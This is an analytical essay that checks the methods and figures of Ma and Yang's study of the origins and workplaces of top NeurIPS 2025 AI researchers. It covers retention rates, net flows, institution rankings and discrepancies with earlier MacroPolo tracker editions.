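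The figures on origin and migration do depend on the missing degrees, so they may be less reliable. *The Economist* estimated that 51% of authors started out in China, six percentage points below Ma and Yang's estimate, but it counted only first authors. The best remedy would be to choose a few hundred of the 15,397 missing authors at random and look up their careers by hand, on personal websites and in published CVs.

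Even 400 of the missing authors would be enough to test whether China or the United States leads. The 95% margin of error on the gap between them would be about 8.5 points. If China led by 6.4 points among those 400, as it does in the study's sample, the plausible range for all the missing authors would run from an American lead of 2.1 points to a Chinese lead of 14.9. That would rule out the 4.3-point American lead needed to reverse the result.

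## How origin, graduate school and workplace became shares and flows

Ma and Yang record three things about each researcher in their sample: where they took a first degree, where they went to graduate school, and where they work now. Kaiming He's career shows how much judgement this can take. He is an author of the most cited research paper of this century, by *Nature*'s count. According to 凤凰网, he studied at Tsinghua University, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. He is now a tenured professor at MIT and a distinguished scientist at Google DeepMind. His origin is clearly China, but his doctorate is Chinese only if Hong Kong counts as part of China. His job in Beijing was Chinese only if a laboratory is classified by its location rather than its owner's, and he now has two workplaces.

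Ma and Yang write that they used the same method as earlier editions, so MacroPolo's rules for such cases presumably still apply unless the 2025 figures show otherwise.

### The country of the first degree

In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan and Zhuang call the country of a researcher's first degree a "rough proxy" for their country of origin.

Defining origin by the country of a researcher's first degree misclassifies some Chinese citizens as American and some foreigners as Chinese. A Chinese citizen who enters Berkeley at 18 counts as American in origin. If she stays in California, she raises the American retention rate, and if she goes home to Shanghai, she counts as an American-origin researcher who left for China. A Pakistani who takes a first degree in Beijing and then a job in Lahore counts as talent that China lost. 凤凰网 presents the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, alongside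 Kaiming He, as an example of Chinese talent in America because she grew up in Sichuan. But Li took her first degree at Princeton, so Ma and Yang's definition makes her origin the United States.

MacroPolo was more careful in 2019, using the country of a researcher's high school when it could find one and the country of the first degree otherwise. It warned that Chinese-born people with American first degrees could still count as American, which would make the Chinese share slightly too low. But MacroPolo was looking up a sample of 69 people with Chinese surnames, and high schools would be much harder to find for 10,280 people.

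None of this affects the headline 41%, which depends only on where people work. It does affect the origin shares and retention rates, but probably not by much. If 200 of the researchers who earned their first degree in the United States and still work there grew up in China, reclassifying them would lower China's retention rate from 68.7% to 66.5%.

### What graduate school adds

The graduate school entry distinguishes someone who has never left China from someone who spent six years at an American university and then went back. Based on first degree and workplace alone, both count as retained.

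An earlier edition, MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), found that 56% of Chinese-origin researchers were in the United States in 2019. Among those who had finished graduate school there, 88% had stayed and only 10% had returned to China. Where researchers went to graduate school therefore seems to have largely determined where they ended up.

A stay rate like this should leave out people who are still studying, because they haven't yet had the chance to leave. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo included only people who worked somewhere other than their graduate school. That left 14 researchers, 11 of them at American institutions, so the margin of error was 22 percentage points. Ma and Yang have data on enough careers to estimate the rate much more precisely.

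Their key takeaways for 2025 nevertheless link first degree to workplace without showing graduate school, as do the detailed counts in Herald Economy. Graduate school results could help explain why China's retention rate rose. If American visa rules are keeping students out, most of the increase should come from people who did their graduate work in China. If better jobs are drawing people home, a larger share of those with American doctorates should now be in China. The test wouldn't be perfect, since good job prospects at home could also persuade students to do their doctorates in China.

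### An American laboratory in Beijing

How a researcher is counted can depend on how workplace is defined. Suppose she took both her degrees at Tsinghua, works at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and has never lived outside China. If workplace means the country where she works, China has retained her. If it means the country where her employer is headquartered, she is added to the American total and counted as a loss for China and a gain for the United States.

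MacroPolo used both rules. In 2019, it went by headquarters. In 2020, it used headquarters to describe the researchers at American institutions, but physical location to show where Chinese graduates had gone. For the 2022 edition, its *Regional Dives* noted that most top researchers in European industry work for American companies, for example at DeepMind in London. That only makes sense if researchers in London count as working in Britain.

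Ma and Yang seem to have used the same rule throughout to assign workplaces to countries. Herald Economy reports how many researchers stayed in, left and moved to each country, and these numbers add up exactly to the workplace totals for both China and the United States. If Ma and Yang had counted flows by location and totals by headquarters, the two would almost certainly have differed by at least a few people.

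The arithmetic fits either rule, and the other evidence is mixed. MacroPolo's 2022 regional figures suggest the rule is location. But Britain has fewer people in the sample than expected from its Paper Copilot total, which could be because DeepMind's London staff count as American or because Google's researchers often leave their degrees off their profiles.

Choosing between location and headquarters is unlikely to affect which country leads. If Ma and Yang used location, switching to headquarters would move people in American companies' Chinese laboratories from China's total to that of the United States. Each move would reduce China's lead of 660 by two, so erasing it would take 330 people. Microsoft has the best known of these laboratories, but it isn't among the ten highest-ranked institutions for 2025. It must therefore have fewer people in the sample worldwide than KAIST, which is third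 and can't have more than 487, the total for all of South Korea. Switching to headquarters would also move some people the other way, because Chinese companies such as ByteDance have researchers in California.

Counting by headquarters rather than location seems to have made little difference in 2019 either. Institutions headquartered in China had 10.6% of researchers that year. Chinese-origin researchers located in China made up about 10% of the sample (29% of all researchers were of Chinese origin, according to MacroPolo, and 34% of those were in China).

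### Doctoral students count as workers

"Works in China" includes people who are studying there. MacroPolo also counted graduate students among the researchers at American institutions. It estimated that sending all international students home would remove more than 60% of the top AI students in the United States and nearly 20% of all top AI researchers there. Dividing the second figure by the first implies that just under a third of the top researchers in the United States were students.

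Ma and Yang must be counting students too. Nine of the ten highest-ranked institutions in 2025 are universities, and KAIST doesn't have enough AI professors to rank above Google without its students.

Including students is reasonable, since they do much of the research. But they often move when they graduate, so their current country is a weaker sign of where they will spend their careers. For example, a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts toward the American total but may be in Shenzhen two years later.

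Students could also explain China's lead. If 35% of the researchers in the United States and 45% of those in China were students, each country would have about 2,300 researchers with jobs. A 10-point gap in the share of students is plausible, given how quickly Chinese universities have increased their presence at NeurIPS. OpenReview profiles include each person's position, so Ma and Yang could publish separate totals for students and employees. Until they do, it is more accurate to say that 41% "work or study in China."

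### Hong Kong, Taiwan and the United Kingdom

MacroPolo counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese in 2019 and probably still did for 2022. Its Asia-Pacific figures for 2022 list smaller places such as Taiwan, Mongolia and Sri Lanka, but not Hong Kong. If Ma and Yang followed the same rule, Kaiming He's Hong Kong doctorate counts as Chinese, and a Tsinghua graduate who teaches in Hong Kong counts as having stayed in China.

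China's lead probably doesn't depend on how Hong Kong was counted. If Hong Kong has its own total, China is ahead without it. If Hong Kong is part of the Chinese total, it would need more than 660 people in the sample to account for the lead. That seems unlikely because it is far more than South Korea has, although several of Hong Kong's universities are very active in AI.

Taiwan appears separately from China in MacroPolo's lists, so a graduate of National Taiwan University shouldn't count as Chinese by origin.

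MacroPolo's regional pages include the United Kingdom in Europe, but the main page for the same edition names it separately from continental Europe. Herald Economy also lists the two separately for 2025, with 312 researchers in the United Kingdom and 706 in Europe. Together they make up 9.9% of the sample, more than twice South Korea's share.

These borders affect the retention rates. The study counts a Cambridge graduate who moves to Zurich as leaving the United Kingdom for Europe, but it counts a German who moves to Paris as staying in Europe. The larger a region is, the fewer moves cross its border, so comparing Europe's 60% retention rate with that of a single country such as South Korea favors Europe.

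### Retention and net flow

Once every researcher has an origin and a workplace, the flows follow from counting. Let O be the number of people in the sample who took a first degree in a country, W the number who work there, and S the number who did both. Then:

- retention rate = S / O
- researchers who left = O − S
- researchers who arrived = W − S
- net flow = (W − S) − (O − S) = W − O

According to Herald Economy, 5,903 people in the sample earned their first degree in China, and 1,847 of them work elsewhere. The other 4,056, or 68.7%, work in China. Another 118 people who work in China came from other countries, which brings the total working there to 4,174.

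For the United States, the same report gives 2,300 arrivals, 155 departures and a workplace total of 3,514. Subtracting the arrivals from the total leaves 1,214 American-origin researchers who stayed. Adding the departures gives 1,369 researchers with an American first degree. These figures agree with the published origin share of 13.3% and retention rate of 88.7%.

The figures for South Korea and Europe can be worked out the same way. Those marked ≈ in the table are calculated from rounded percentages, so they could be off by a few people. The European column is based on the assumption that the United Kingdom is counted separately for first degrees as well as for workplaces.

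| | China | United States | South Korea | Europe without the UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took a first degree there | 5,903 | 1,369 | ≈586 | ≈658 |
| Stayed | 4,056 | 1,214 | ≈452 | ≈395 |
| Left | 1,847 | 155 | ≈134 | ≈263 |
| Arrived | 118 | 2,300 | ≈35 | ≈311 |
| Work there | 4,174 | 3,514 | 487 | 706 |
| Retention rate | 68.7% | 88.7% | 77.2% | 60.1% |
| Net flow | −1,729 | +2,145 | ≈−99 | ≈+48 |
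| Share of workforce from elsewhere | 3% | 65% | ≈7% | ≈44% |

China can have the most researchers and also the largest net loss because so many people start out there. If everyone worked where they took their first degree, China would lead the United States by 4,534 people. Migration takes 1,729 from China and adds 2,145 to the United States, which reduces the lead to 660.

A country's net flow is its workplace total minus its origin total, because the people who stayed cancel out. It therefore adds no information to the two shares. The retention rate does, because two countries with the same net flow can have very different amounts of movement. Europe and South Korea both have a net flow close to zero relative to the size of the sample, but Europe exchanges large numbers of researchers with the rest of the world, while nearly everyone who works in South Korea also studied there. MacroPolo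 noticed the same thing about South Korea in 2022, describing the talent pool that KAIST helped to build and keep as "entirely domestic".

Europe attracts slightly more people than it loses, which is a little surprising because Ma and Yang write that it has "continued to falter". It does keep a smaller share of its graduates than the other three. South Korea, which they praise for its gains, loses about 100 more people than it attracts.

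Worldwide, arrivals and departures have to balance. The United States gained 416 more people than China lost, so all other countries together must have had a net loss of 416. India probably accounted for a good part of that loss. About 411 people in the sample took a first degree there, but India isn't among the six largest workplaces, so fewer than 271 work there.

Raw net flows such as +2,145 also depend on sample size. If the same proportions held for all 25,677 authors, the American net gain would be about 5,400 and the Chinese net loss about 4,300. Net flows from different editions are therefore comparable only after each is divided by its sample size.

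### Where 30 to 1 comes from

The study's ratio of 30 to 1 compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with American-origin researchers in China. According to Herald Economy, 21.2% of the 5,903 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, or about 1,251 people. Dividing by 30 gives roughly 42 American-origin researchers in China.

The 1,251 Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States slightly outnumber the 1,214 American-origin researchers who work there. Origin here means the country of a researcher's first degree. In 2020, MacroPolo considered what would happen if every Chinese-origin researcher in America went home. With the 2025 numbers, the United States would lose 36% of its researchers and China's total would rise by 30%.

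Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States outnumber American-origin researchers working in China by 30 to 1, and much of that ratio comes from the sizes of the two groups. There are 4.3 times as many Chinese-origin researchers as American-origin ones, so the ratio would be 4.3 to 1 even if both groups were equally likely to work in the other country. But 21.2% of the Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and about 3.1% of the American-origin researchers work in China, so a Chinese-origin researcher is about seven times as likely to work in the other country. That seven to one ratio is a better measure of how attractive each country is to the other's graduates.

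The ratio is also imprecise because 42 is a small number. Even if the sample were random, sampling error means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 22 to 40. Coding errors could also shift the ratio, which would rise to 39 if ten of the 42 were mistakes.

Some of the 42 are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and returned home. If half of them are, at most 21 grew up in the United States and moved to China, and the ratio would be about 60 to 1. The Straits Times cited the study's figure in a story about China's difficulty in recruiting foreigners, and the count may well make China look better at recruiting them than it is.

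### Flows without dates

Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025", meaning that 2,145 more people in the sample worked in the United States in 2025 than had earned a first degree there. The figure doesn't measure arrivals minus departures during that year, since a professor who left Beijing in 1995 and a student who left in 2024 each count once.

The ratio compares two groups of people by where they are, and neither group needs to have moved recently. Press reports have also misread it as a comparison of recent moves. IANS wrote that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States in 2025, one "made the reverse move" to China.

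Some moves don't show up in a country's net flow. When a Chinese-origin researcher leaves California for Singapore, the American net gain falls by one, but China's net loss stays the same because the person was already abroad. Net flows, like the retention rate, can also change when nobody moves. If 100 Chinese doctoral students already in the United States publish at NeurIPS for the first time, China's net loss and the American net gain both grow by 100.

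Measuring recent migration requires looking up the same people twice. Sheehan and Zhuang did this for 100 of the 675 researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, those who had taken a first degree in China and were at American institutions that year. Ma and Yang could partly measure recent migration with the data they have, because OpenReview has a field for the start date of each position. Counting only people who changed country in the last two or three years would come much closer to measuring a flow, although it would still miss anyone who stopped publishing at NeurIPS after moving.

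### The ranking of institutions

Herald Economy gives the ten highest-ranked institutions for 2025:

1. Peking University
2. Tsinghua University
3. KAIST
4. Shanghai Jiao Tong University
5. MIT
6. Stanford University
7. Google
8. University of Science and Technology of China
9. Zhejiang University
10. University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign

Five are Chinese universities, four are American, and Google is the only company.

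Ma and Yang write of "producing top AI talent", but the ranking goes by authors' affiliations, as Herald Economy's article confirms. A ranking by first degree would look quite different. In *The Economist*'s analysis of the 2025 conference, which 凤凰网 summarises, nine of the ten universities where the most authors took their first degrees were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors and MIT for 1%.

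"Producing" is partly accurate, though, because students count as workers at their university. Many of the people who put KAIST in third place are presumably doctoral students it is still training. But once graduates join another employer, such as Google, they count for that employer instead of the university, so the ranking is a poor guide to which universities produce the most talent over time.

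Institution rankings also depend on how people with more than one affiliation are counted. MacroPolo ranked institutions by a "fractional count of authors", which probably means that someone with two affiliations counts as half a person at each. Kaiming He would then count as half a person at MIT and half at Google. If each institution got full credit for such people, Google would benefit more than most, since companies often share senior researchers with universities.

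A different count of the same conference shows how much such choices can matter. Praas and colleagues counted author affiliations on all the accepted papers, without requiring a full career history. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* (2025) reports that this put Tsinghua first, Google second, Peking University third and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences fourth. In Ma and Yang's ranking, Google is seventh and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences isn't in the top ten.

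Fractional counting could explain part of the difference for the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, because many of its students work at one of the Academy's research institutes and may list both. Internships could affect Google's result, because a doctoral student who spends a summer there may put Google on the resulting paper while their OpenReview profile still lists the university as their main affiliation. Google may also have lost some places because of incomplete profiles.

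Tsinghua and Peking University are in the top three in both rankings and on Paper Copilot, so their position near the top is secure. Which of them comes first depends on the method. KAIST's third place is much less certain, because it isn't in Paper Copilot's top eight. South Korean researchers seem unusually likely to have full career histories, which would help KAIST in Ma and Yang's ranking but not in one that includes every author.

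## The 2022 baseline and the earlier MacroPolo trackers

Some of Ma and Yang's figures for 2022 differ from those MacroPolo published for the same conference. This weakens every change they report, including KAIST's rise from fifteenth place to third, because each depends as much on the 2022 figure as on the 2025 one. Ma and Yang found that 46.4% of top researchers worked in the United States in 2022, while MacroPolo found about 42%. China overtakes the United States by 2025 with either figure, but part of one key takeaway, about Chinese researchers in America, reverses with MacroPolo's figures.

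### Tracker 1.0

MacroPolo began with its sample of 69 authors with Chinese surnames from the 2018 conference. It also estimated how many of the 15,616 people who had published at NeurIPS over a decade came from China. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* estimated that about 2,800 had a first degree from China and that about 2,050 of those worked abroad, give or take 19%.

Tracker 1.0 extended this work to researchers from every country and covered 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. The Paulson Institute stressed in its press release, *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020), that the movement of talent favoured the United States.

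Accounts of the sampling differ slightly. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the tracker, says the sample consisted of everyone who wrote a randomly chosen subset of papers. *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, a news summary, says individual authors were chosen at random. The blog post is more specific, and its version would explain the total of 675 people, since someone drawing individual authors would probably have stopped at a round number. At about 3.8 authors per paper, 675 people would come from roughly 180 papers.

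Whether MacroPolo drew individual authors or papers affects the margin of error, because co-authors often work in the same country. Four authors from one Tsinghua laboratory give little more information about where researchers work than one of them does. The 95% margin on the American share is 3.7 percentage points if MacroPolo drew authors individually, and 7.2 points if it drew papers and co-authors always worked in the same country. The real figure is presumably between the two.

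Even the wider margin was too small to affect the 2019 ranking. MacroPolo found nearly 60% of the sample at American institutions, 10.6% at Chinese institutions and 10.2% at European institutions. Of the researchers sampled, 53% worked outside the country where they had earned their first degree.

### Tracker 2.0

NeurIPS meets every year, but MacroPolo didn't count its authors every year, as Damien Ma explained in the interview *Inside the China-US Competition for AI Experts*. Tracker 2.0 used the 2022 conference. By then about 42% of top researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China. MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024), whose writer talked to the tracker's authors, gives the same 28% for China and "two-fifths" for the United States. Ma and Yang's 46.4% is closer to a half than to two-fifths, so the difference between the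 editions isn't just rounding. (The number 42% also appears in the text of Tracker 2.0 with another meaning, as the share of researchers who work outside their home country.)

MacroPolo described that second 42% as a fall of 13 points since 2019, which implies a 2019 figure of 55%, but in 2020 it had published 53%. MacroPolo apparently revised its earlier results, or calculated them slightly differently, before Carnegie China took over the series.

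Researchers of Chinese origin were much less common in the top 2% than in the broader group. According to MIT Technology Review, they made up 26% of the top 2% in 2022, up from 10% in 2019, while Americans made up 28%. In the broader group, 47% of researchers had first degrees from China in 2022.

*The Global AI Talent Tracker* that was on MacroPolo's archive site in 2026 is a different "Version 3.0" from Ma and Yang's edition. It has 4,622 researchers, and it appeared on the site even though MacroPolo had announced that it would publish nothing more there.

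The table sets the editions side by side. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from published counts and percentages.

| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Ma and Yang | 2025, Ma and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work in China | 10.6% | 28% | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| Work elsewhere | ≈30% | ≈30% | ≈26.5% | ≈25.2% |
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | 46.3% | 57.4% |
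| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| First degree in South Korea | 2% | 2% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 34% | at most ≈60% | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Chinese-origin share of researchers in the US | 29% | 38% | ≈31.7% | ≈35.6% |
| Chinese- and American-origin share of researchers in the US | 58% | 75% | ≈70% | ≈70% |

### What the baseline changes

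The choice of 2022 figures hardly changes the result for China. Its share of top researchers rose by 13.5 percentage points between 2022 and 2025 on Ma and Yang's baseline, or by 12.6 points on MacroPolo's. Both increases are smaller than the rise of at least 16 points between 2019 and 2022.

The American decline looks quite different depending on the baseline. With Ma and Yang's baseline, the United States fell steadily, losing about 13 points in the first three years and 12 in the next three. With MacroPolo's figure, it lost 17 points and then 8, so the decline slowed by about half. Projecting the trend to 2028 would therefore give very different results.

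The source of China's gain also depends on the baseline. Nearly all of the gain came at the expense of the United States on Ma and Yang's baseline, but on MacroPolo's, the rest of the world's share fell from about 30% to 25%, which accounts for more than a third of the gain.

The number of authors working in the United States almost certainly grew in either case. NeurIPS 2022 had 2,671 papers, and at about four authors per paper it would have had about 11,000 authors, 4,600 to 5,100 of them in the United States. Applying Ma and Yang's shares to all authors in 2025 gives about 8,800 in the United States. Even after subtracting a tenth to allow for the datasets papers, that is an increase of more than half. China's total more than tripled over the same period.

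### Did the Chinese share of American researchers rise or fall?

Ma and Yang's second key takeaway is that the United States remains a magnet for top researchers, particularly Chinese ones. As evidence, they write that the share of researchers in the United States with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. However, MacroPolo's earlier edition put the 2022 share at 38%, which would mean the share fell by about 2 points.

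The 4-point rise can be calculated from the counts in Herald Economy. In the 2022 data, 1,460 people had taken a first degree in China, and 464 of them (31.8%) worked in the United States. The 1,460 were 46.3% of the sample, so the whole sample must have had about 3,150 people. Of these, 1,463 (46.4%) worked in the United States, so the Chinese-origin share of US-based researchers was 464 out of 1,463, or 31.7%. The same calculation for 2025 gives 1,251 out of 3,514, or 35.6%.

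MacroPolo's figure of 38% for researchers of Chinese origin fits the other figures in Tracker 2.0. MacroPolo wrote that researchers of American and Chinese origin together made up 75% of the top researchers at American institutions. Americans were 18% of the whole sample, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. If 89% of them worked in the United States, as in 2025, they would have made up 38% of the top researchers at American institutions, which leaves 37% for researchers of Chinese origin.

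Ma and Yang's 2022 data can't produce that 75%. Their sample included about 624 people with an American first degree, of whom about ten worked in China. Even if all the others worked in the United States, they and the 464 Chinese-origin researchers would make up only 74% of the total there. If 89% of them worked there, the combined share would be about 70%, the same as in 2025.

Taken on its own, the rise from 31.7% to 35.6% is probably more than chance. If both samples are random, the 95% margin of error on the rise is about 2.9 points, so the true rise would be between about 1 and 7 points. But the two published versions of the 2022 figure differ by 6 points, which is more than the 3.9-point rise.

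The share of China's graduates who work in the United States fell from 31.8% in 2022 to 21.2% in 2025, so the increase that IANS reported can't refer to that share.

### Possible reasons for the mismatch

Chinese-origin researchers in the United States made up 16% of MacroPolo's whole sample (38% of the 42% who worked there) and 14.7% of Ma and Yang's 2022 sample. Everyone else working in the United States made up 26% of MacroPolo's sample and 31.7% of Ma and Yang's. A good explanation of the difference therefore has to account for both the lower Chinese-origin share and the larger increase in everyone else's share.

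One possibility is that Ma and Yang applied their full-history rule to the 2022 data and MacroPolo hadn't. Dropping people whose education is unknown can change workplace totals. For the rule to turn 42% and 28% into 46.4% and 27.1%, researchers in the United States would have to be 14% more likely than researchers in China to have a full history. That's believable, since a comparison with Paper Copilot's 2025 totals suggests a 12% difference in the same direction.

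But the rule can't easily explain the 38%. MacroPolo couldn't assign an origin to anyone whose first degree was unknown, so it must also have counted only people whose first degrees it had found. The rule would remove only those with no known graduate school, and there were probably too few of them to move the share by 6 points.

Counting by headquarters instead of location would explain Ma and Yang's workplace figures better than their figures on researchers' origins. It would put a German at DeepMind in London into the American total. Ma and Yang's share for the United States is 4.4 percentage points higher than MacroPolo's, while their shares are 0.9 points lower for China and 3.5 points lower for everywhere else. That is roughly what one might expect from counting American companies' foreign laboratories as American. But this would also add Chinese-origin researchers, such as those at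 Microsoft in Beijing, and Ma and Yang's American total includes fewer Chinese-origin researchers than MacroPolo's did.

MacroPolo may instead have assigned researchers by their employer's headquarters for the 38% alone, as it had for the equivalent figure in 2020. If Ma and Yang went by location, their 31.7% would be lower because it left out Chinese staff at American laboratories in China. But raising it to 38% would take at least 148 such people, about one in six of the researchers in the 2022 sample who worked in China. That seems far too many, since even Microsoft ranked only sixth among institutions that year. A smaller number could explain part of the gap.

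Fractional counting is the weakest of the three explanations. MacroPolo used it to rank institutions. If it also used it for countries, someone with jobs at Stanford and Google would still add one person to the American total. Fractional counting that splits each paper among its authors could have a larger effect, because people on long author lists would count for less.

South Korea's share is hard to explain in any of the three ways. It produced 2% of top researchers in 2022 in MacroPolo's figures and 4.8% in Ma and Yang's, or about 60 people versus 150 in a sample of 3,150. Counting workplaces by headquarters doesn't affect researchers' countries of origin. For fractional counting to explain the gap, Korean researchers' papers would need more than twice as many authors as everyone else's.

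The simplest explanation is that the two sets of figures come from different samples. In its regional pages for Tracker 2.0, MacroPolo warned that its sample included fewer than 35 researchers for the whole Middle East. That would be about 1% of a sample of 3,150, which is surprisingly low for a region that includes Israel and Iran. If the region's real share was 3%, MacroPolo's sample had fewer than 1,200 people. Ma and Yang also rank Nanyang Technological University 29th for 2022, although MacroPolo published only the top 25, so they had more than the published results.

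A sample of about 1,100 authors, drawn paper by paper, could produce the gaps in the American figures by chance. South Korea's 2% would still be unlikely, but possible, because leaving out one Korean laboratory's paper removes several Korean researchers at once. Ma and Yang's description also supports chance as the explanation, since they say the method is the same and name sample size as the main difference between the editions.

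If the 3,150 are a larger sample of the 2022 authors, 31.7% is a better estimate than 38%, and the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States probably rose. But this inference rests on a few odd numbers. A safer conclusion is that somewhat more than a third of top researchers in the United States came from Chinese universities in 2025, and that the share was similar three years earlier.

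### How much of China's gain comes from retention

China's retention rate rose from 34% in 2019, about the same as in MacroPolo's 2018 analysis, to 56.6% in 2022 and 68.7% in 2025. Over the same six years, the share of top researchers with a Chinese first degree rose from 29% to 57.4%. Both changes increase the number of top researchers working in China.

The share of the sample that both studied and works in China is the origin share o multiplied by the retention rate r. The change in that product splits exactly into two parts:

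Δ(o × r) = Δo × (average r) + Δr × (average o)

where Δ means the change between two years and each average is the midpoint of those years. Between 2022 and 2025, o rose by 11.1 points and r averaged 62.7%, so the growth in Chinese-origin researchers contributed 7.0 points. The retention rate rose by 12.1 points and o averaged 51.9%, which gives another 6.3. Foreign-origin researchers in China added only about 0.3, since there were roughly 28 of them in the 2022 sample and 118 in the much larger 2025 one. (The parts add up to slightly more than 13.5 because of rounding.)

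The roughly even split between origin (more Chinese graduates) and higher retention doesn't depend much on the baseline. With MacroPolo's 47% and 28% for 2022, origin accounts for 53% to 58% of the total, depending on how many of the people working in China had studied elsewhere. The gain between 2019 and 2022 also split about evenly, with 7.8 points from origin and 8.5 from retention.

The retention half doesn't measure how many people better jobs or stricter visas kept in China, since it also depends on where researchers went to graduate school, which may matter more. MIT Technology Review reported that in 2022, 90% of researchers who had gone to graduate school in China stayed there, and 80% of those who had gone in the United States stayed in the United States. Suppose that 90% of Chinese-origin researchers with a Chinese graduate education work in China, as do 10% of those who studied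 abroad. If the proportion going to graduate school in China rises from 59% to 74%, retention rises from 57% to 69%, even if graduates in each group make the same choices as before about where to work.

Ruihan Huang, a lead author of Tracker 2.0, gave MIT Technology Review a similar explanation for the earlier increase in Chinese talent. Huang said China had dramatically expanded its university programmes, to some 2,000 AI majors, while building an industry to employ the graduates. Many of those students would have been too young to publish at NeurIPS in 2022, so some of the effect should appear only in the 2025 figures.

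### The fall from 46 to 1 to 30 to 1

Ma and Yang count 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China in 2022, and 30 in 2025. They conclude that the imbalance has shrunk. But the 2022 sample had only 464 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, so the 46-to-1 ratio implies about ten American-origin researchers in China.

A count of ten is very uncertain. If MacroPolo or Ma and Yang had drawn another random sample of the same size, they could easily have found six or fourteen. The 95% range for the ratio runs from about 25 to 1 to 97 to 1, which includes 30 to 1. Five more people would have made the 2022 ratio 31 to 1, and there would have been no fall to report. Even allowing for the larger 2025 sample, a difference this big would occur by chance more than one time in five.

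The relative odds of moving are better evidence that the exchange has become less lopsided. In 2022, 31.8% of Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States and about 1.6% of American-origin researchers worked in China, so Chinese-origin researchers were about twenty times as likely to work in the other country. By 2025 they were about seven times as likely. The 2022 ratio also depends on a count of ten people, but its plausible range starts at about eleven times, above the range for 2025.

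The two comparisons differ because the groups grew at different speeds. There were 2.3 Chinese-origin researchers for each American-origin one in 2022 and 4.3 in 2025. The faster growth of the Chinese-origin group pushed the raw ratio up, which offset much of the effect of the fall in the odds. The share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States dropped by a third, and the share of American-origin researchers working in China roughly doubled, from about 1.6% to 3.1%. The doubling accounts for more of the fall in the odds than the drop does, but it is less certain because the starting share represents only ten people.

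The American net gain rose from about 840 people to 2,145, but as a share of the sample it fell from 26.6% to 20.9%. China's net loss also fell, from 19.2% to 16.8% of the sample.

### Is it the same methodology?

Ma and Yang write that they "held to the same methodology as previous editions", which is true of the basic design. All three editions sample researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, define origin by first degree, and follow each person from college to a current workplace, so their national shares at least measure the same thing.

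Their description of the series as a "continuous longitudinal study" is less accurate. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, but the trackers sample a new group of authors each time and have covered only three conferences in six years. They can show how the make-up of the conference changed, but not which researchers moved.

The most important change is how authors enter the sample. A researcher looking up a random list of authors can fill most gaps by searching personal websites, CVs and university pages, while software working from OpenReview profiles depends on what people entered. Both methods miss some authors, who may not be the same ones in each case.

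Searching by hand seems to miss some researchers in China. In its 2018 analysis, MacroPolo left out some authors with Chinese surnames at Chinese institutions because it couldn't find where they had earned their first degrees. Those people may well have OpenReview profiles that list those degrees. If the same thing happened in 2022, part of China's gain comes from better records.

Suppose that authors in China were 20% less likely than other authors to be traceable in 2022, but equally likely in 2025. China's true share in 2022 would then have been 31.7% instead of 27.1%, and its gain since then would be a third smaller. The United States would still have led in 2022, with 43.5%. China would have led that year only if authors in the United States had been at least 1.7 times as likely to be traceable as authors in China, which is hard to believe. So a change in method could have made China's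 rise look faster than it was, but it is very unlikely to account for the whole rise.

None of this applies if Ma and Yang rebuilt the 2022 sample from profiles, as its size might suggest. Their comparison would then be fairer than one with MacroPolo's published figures, and "the same methodology" would describe the two columns in their study more accurately than it describes the series.

Two checks would settle most of the doubt about the change of method. Ma and Yang could process every NeurIPS 2022 author with the software they used for 2025, using the dates on each profile to find the person's job at the time. They could also look up 675 randomly chosen 2025 authors by hand, the same number MacroPolo covered for 2019. If the hand-checked shares came out near 41% and 34%, the change of method would matter much less.

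## How other counts of AI talent differ

China has 1.2 times as many AI researchers as the United States in Ma and Yang's sample and 3.6 times as many according to Digital Science, a research data company. *Research and Development*, a summary from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, ranks the United States first, but the ranking uses a dataset that leaves out China. The three counts also cover populations that have little in common, so their results are less contradictory than they look.

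### First authors at NeurIPS 2025

In March 2026, *The Economist* published the count most similar to Ma and Yang's. It covers the same conference but includes only the first author of each paper, who usually did most of the work and is often a doctoral student. The reported totals are 2,152 first authors in China and 1,810 in the United States. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* gives China's share as around 37%. Since 2,152 is 37.0% of 5,823, *The Economist* seems to have used nearly all the accepted papers.

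China's total is 19% higher than the US total in both counts. Its lead in percentage points is slightly smaller among first authors (5.9 versus 6.4) because 32% of them work outside China and the United States, compared with 25% of the people in Ma and Yang's sample.

China's lead among first authors and its lead among all authors could easily have differed more. A paper by eight people in Hangzhou adds one person to a count of first authors and up to eight to a count of all authors. If a Stanford student is first author of a paper with four people in Beijing, the paper adds one person to the American total in a first-author count and none to China's. In a count of all authors, it adds one to the American total and four to China's. If papers led from China had 10% more distinct authors than papers led from the United States, a 19% lead among first authors would become a 31% lead among all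 authors. Either the two groups of papers don't differ in this way or something else offsets the difference.

This agreement is the best evidence so far that including the 15,397 authors missing from Ma and Yang's sample would not have shown an American lead. Ma and Yang could use only people who had listed their full education, but a first author's workplace is normally printed on the paper. The agreement is weaker evidence about senior researchers, who are seldom first authors and are the most likely to have gaps in their profiles.

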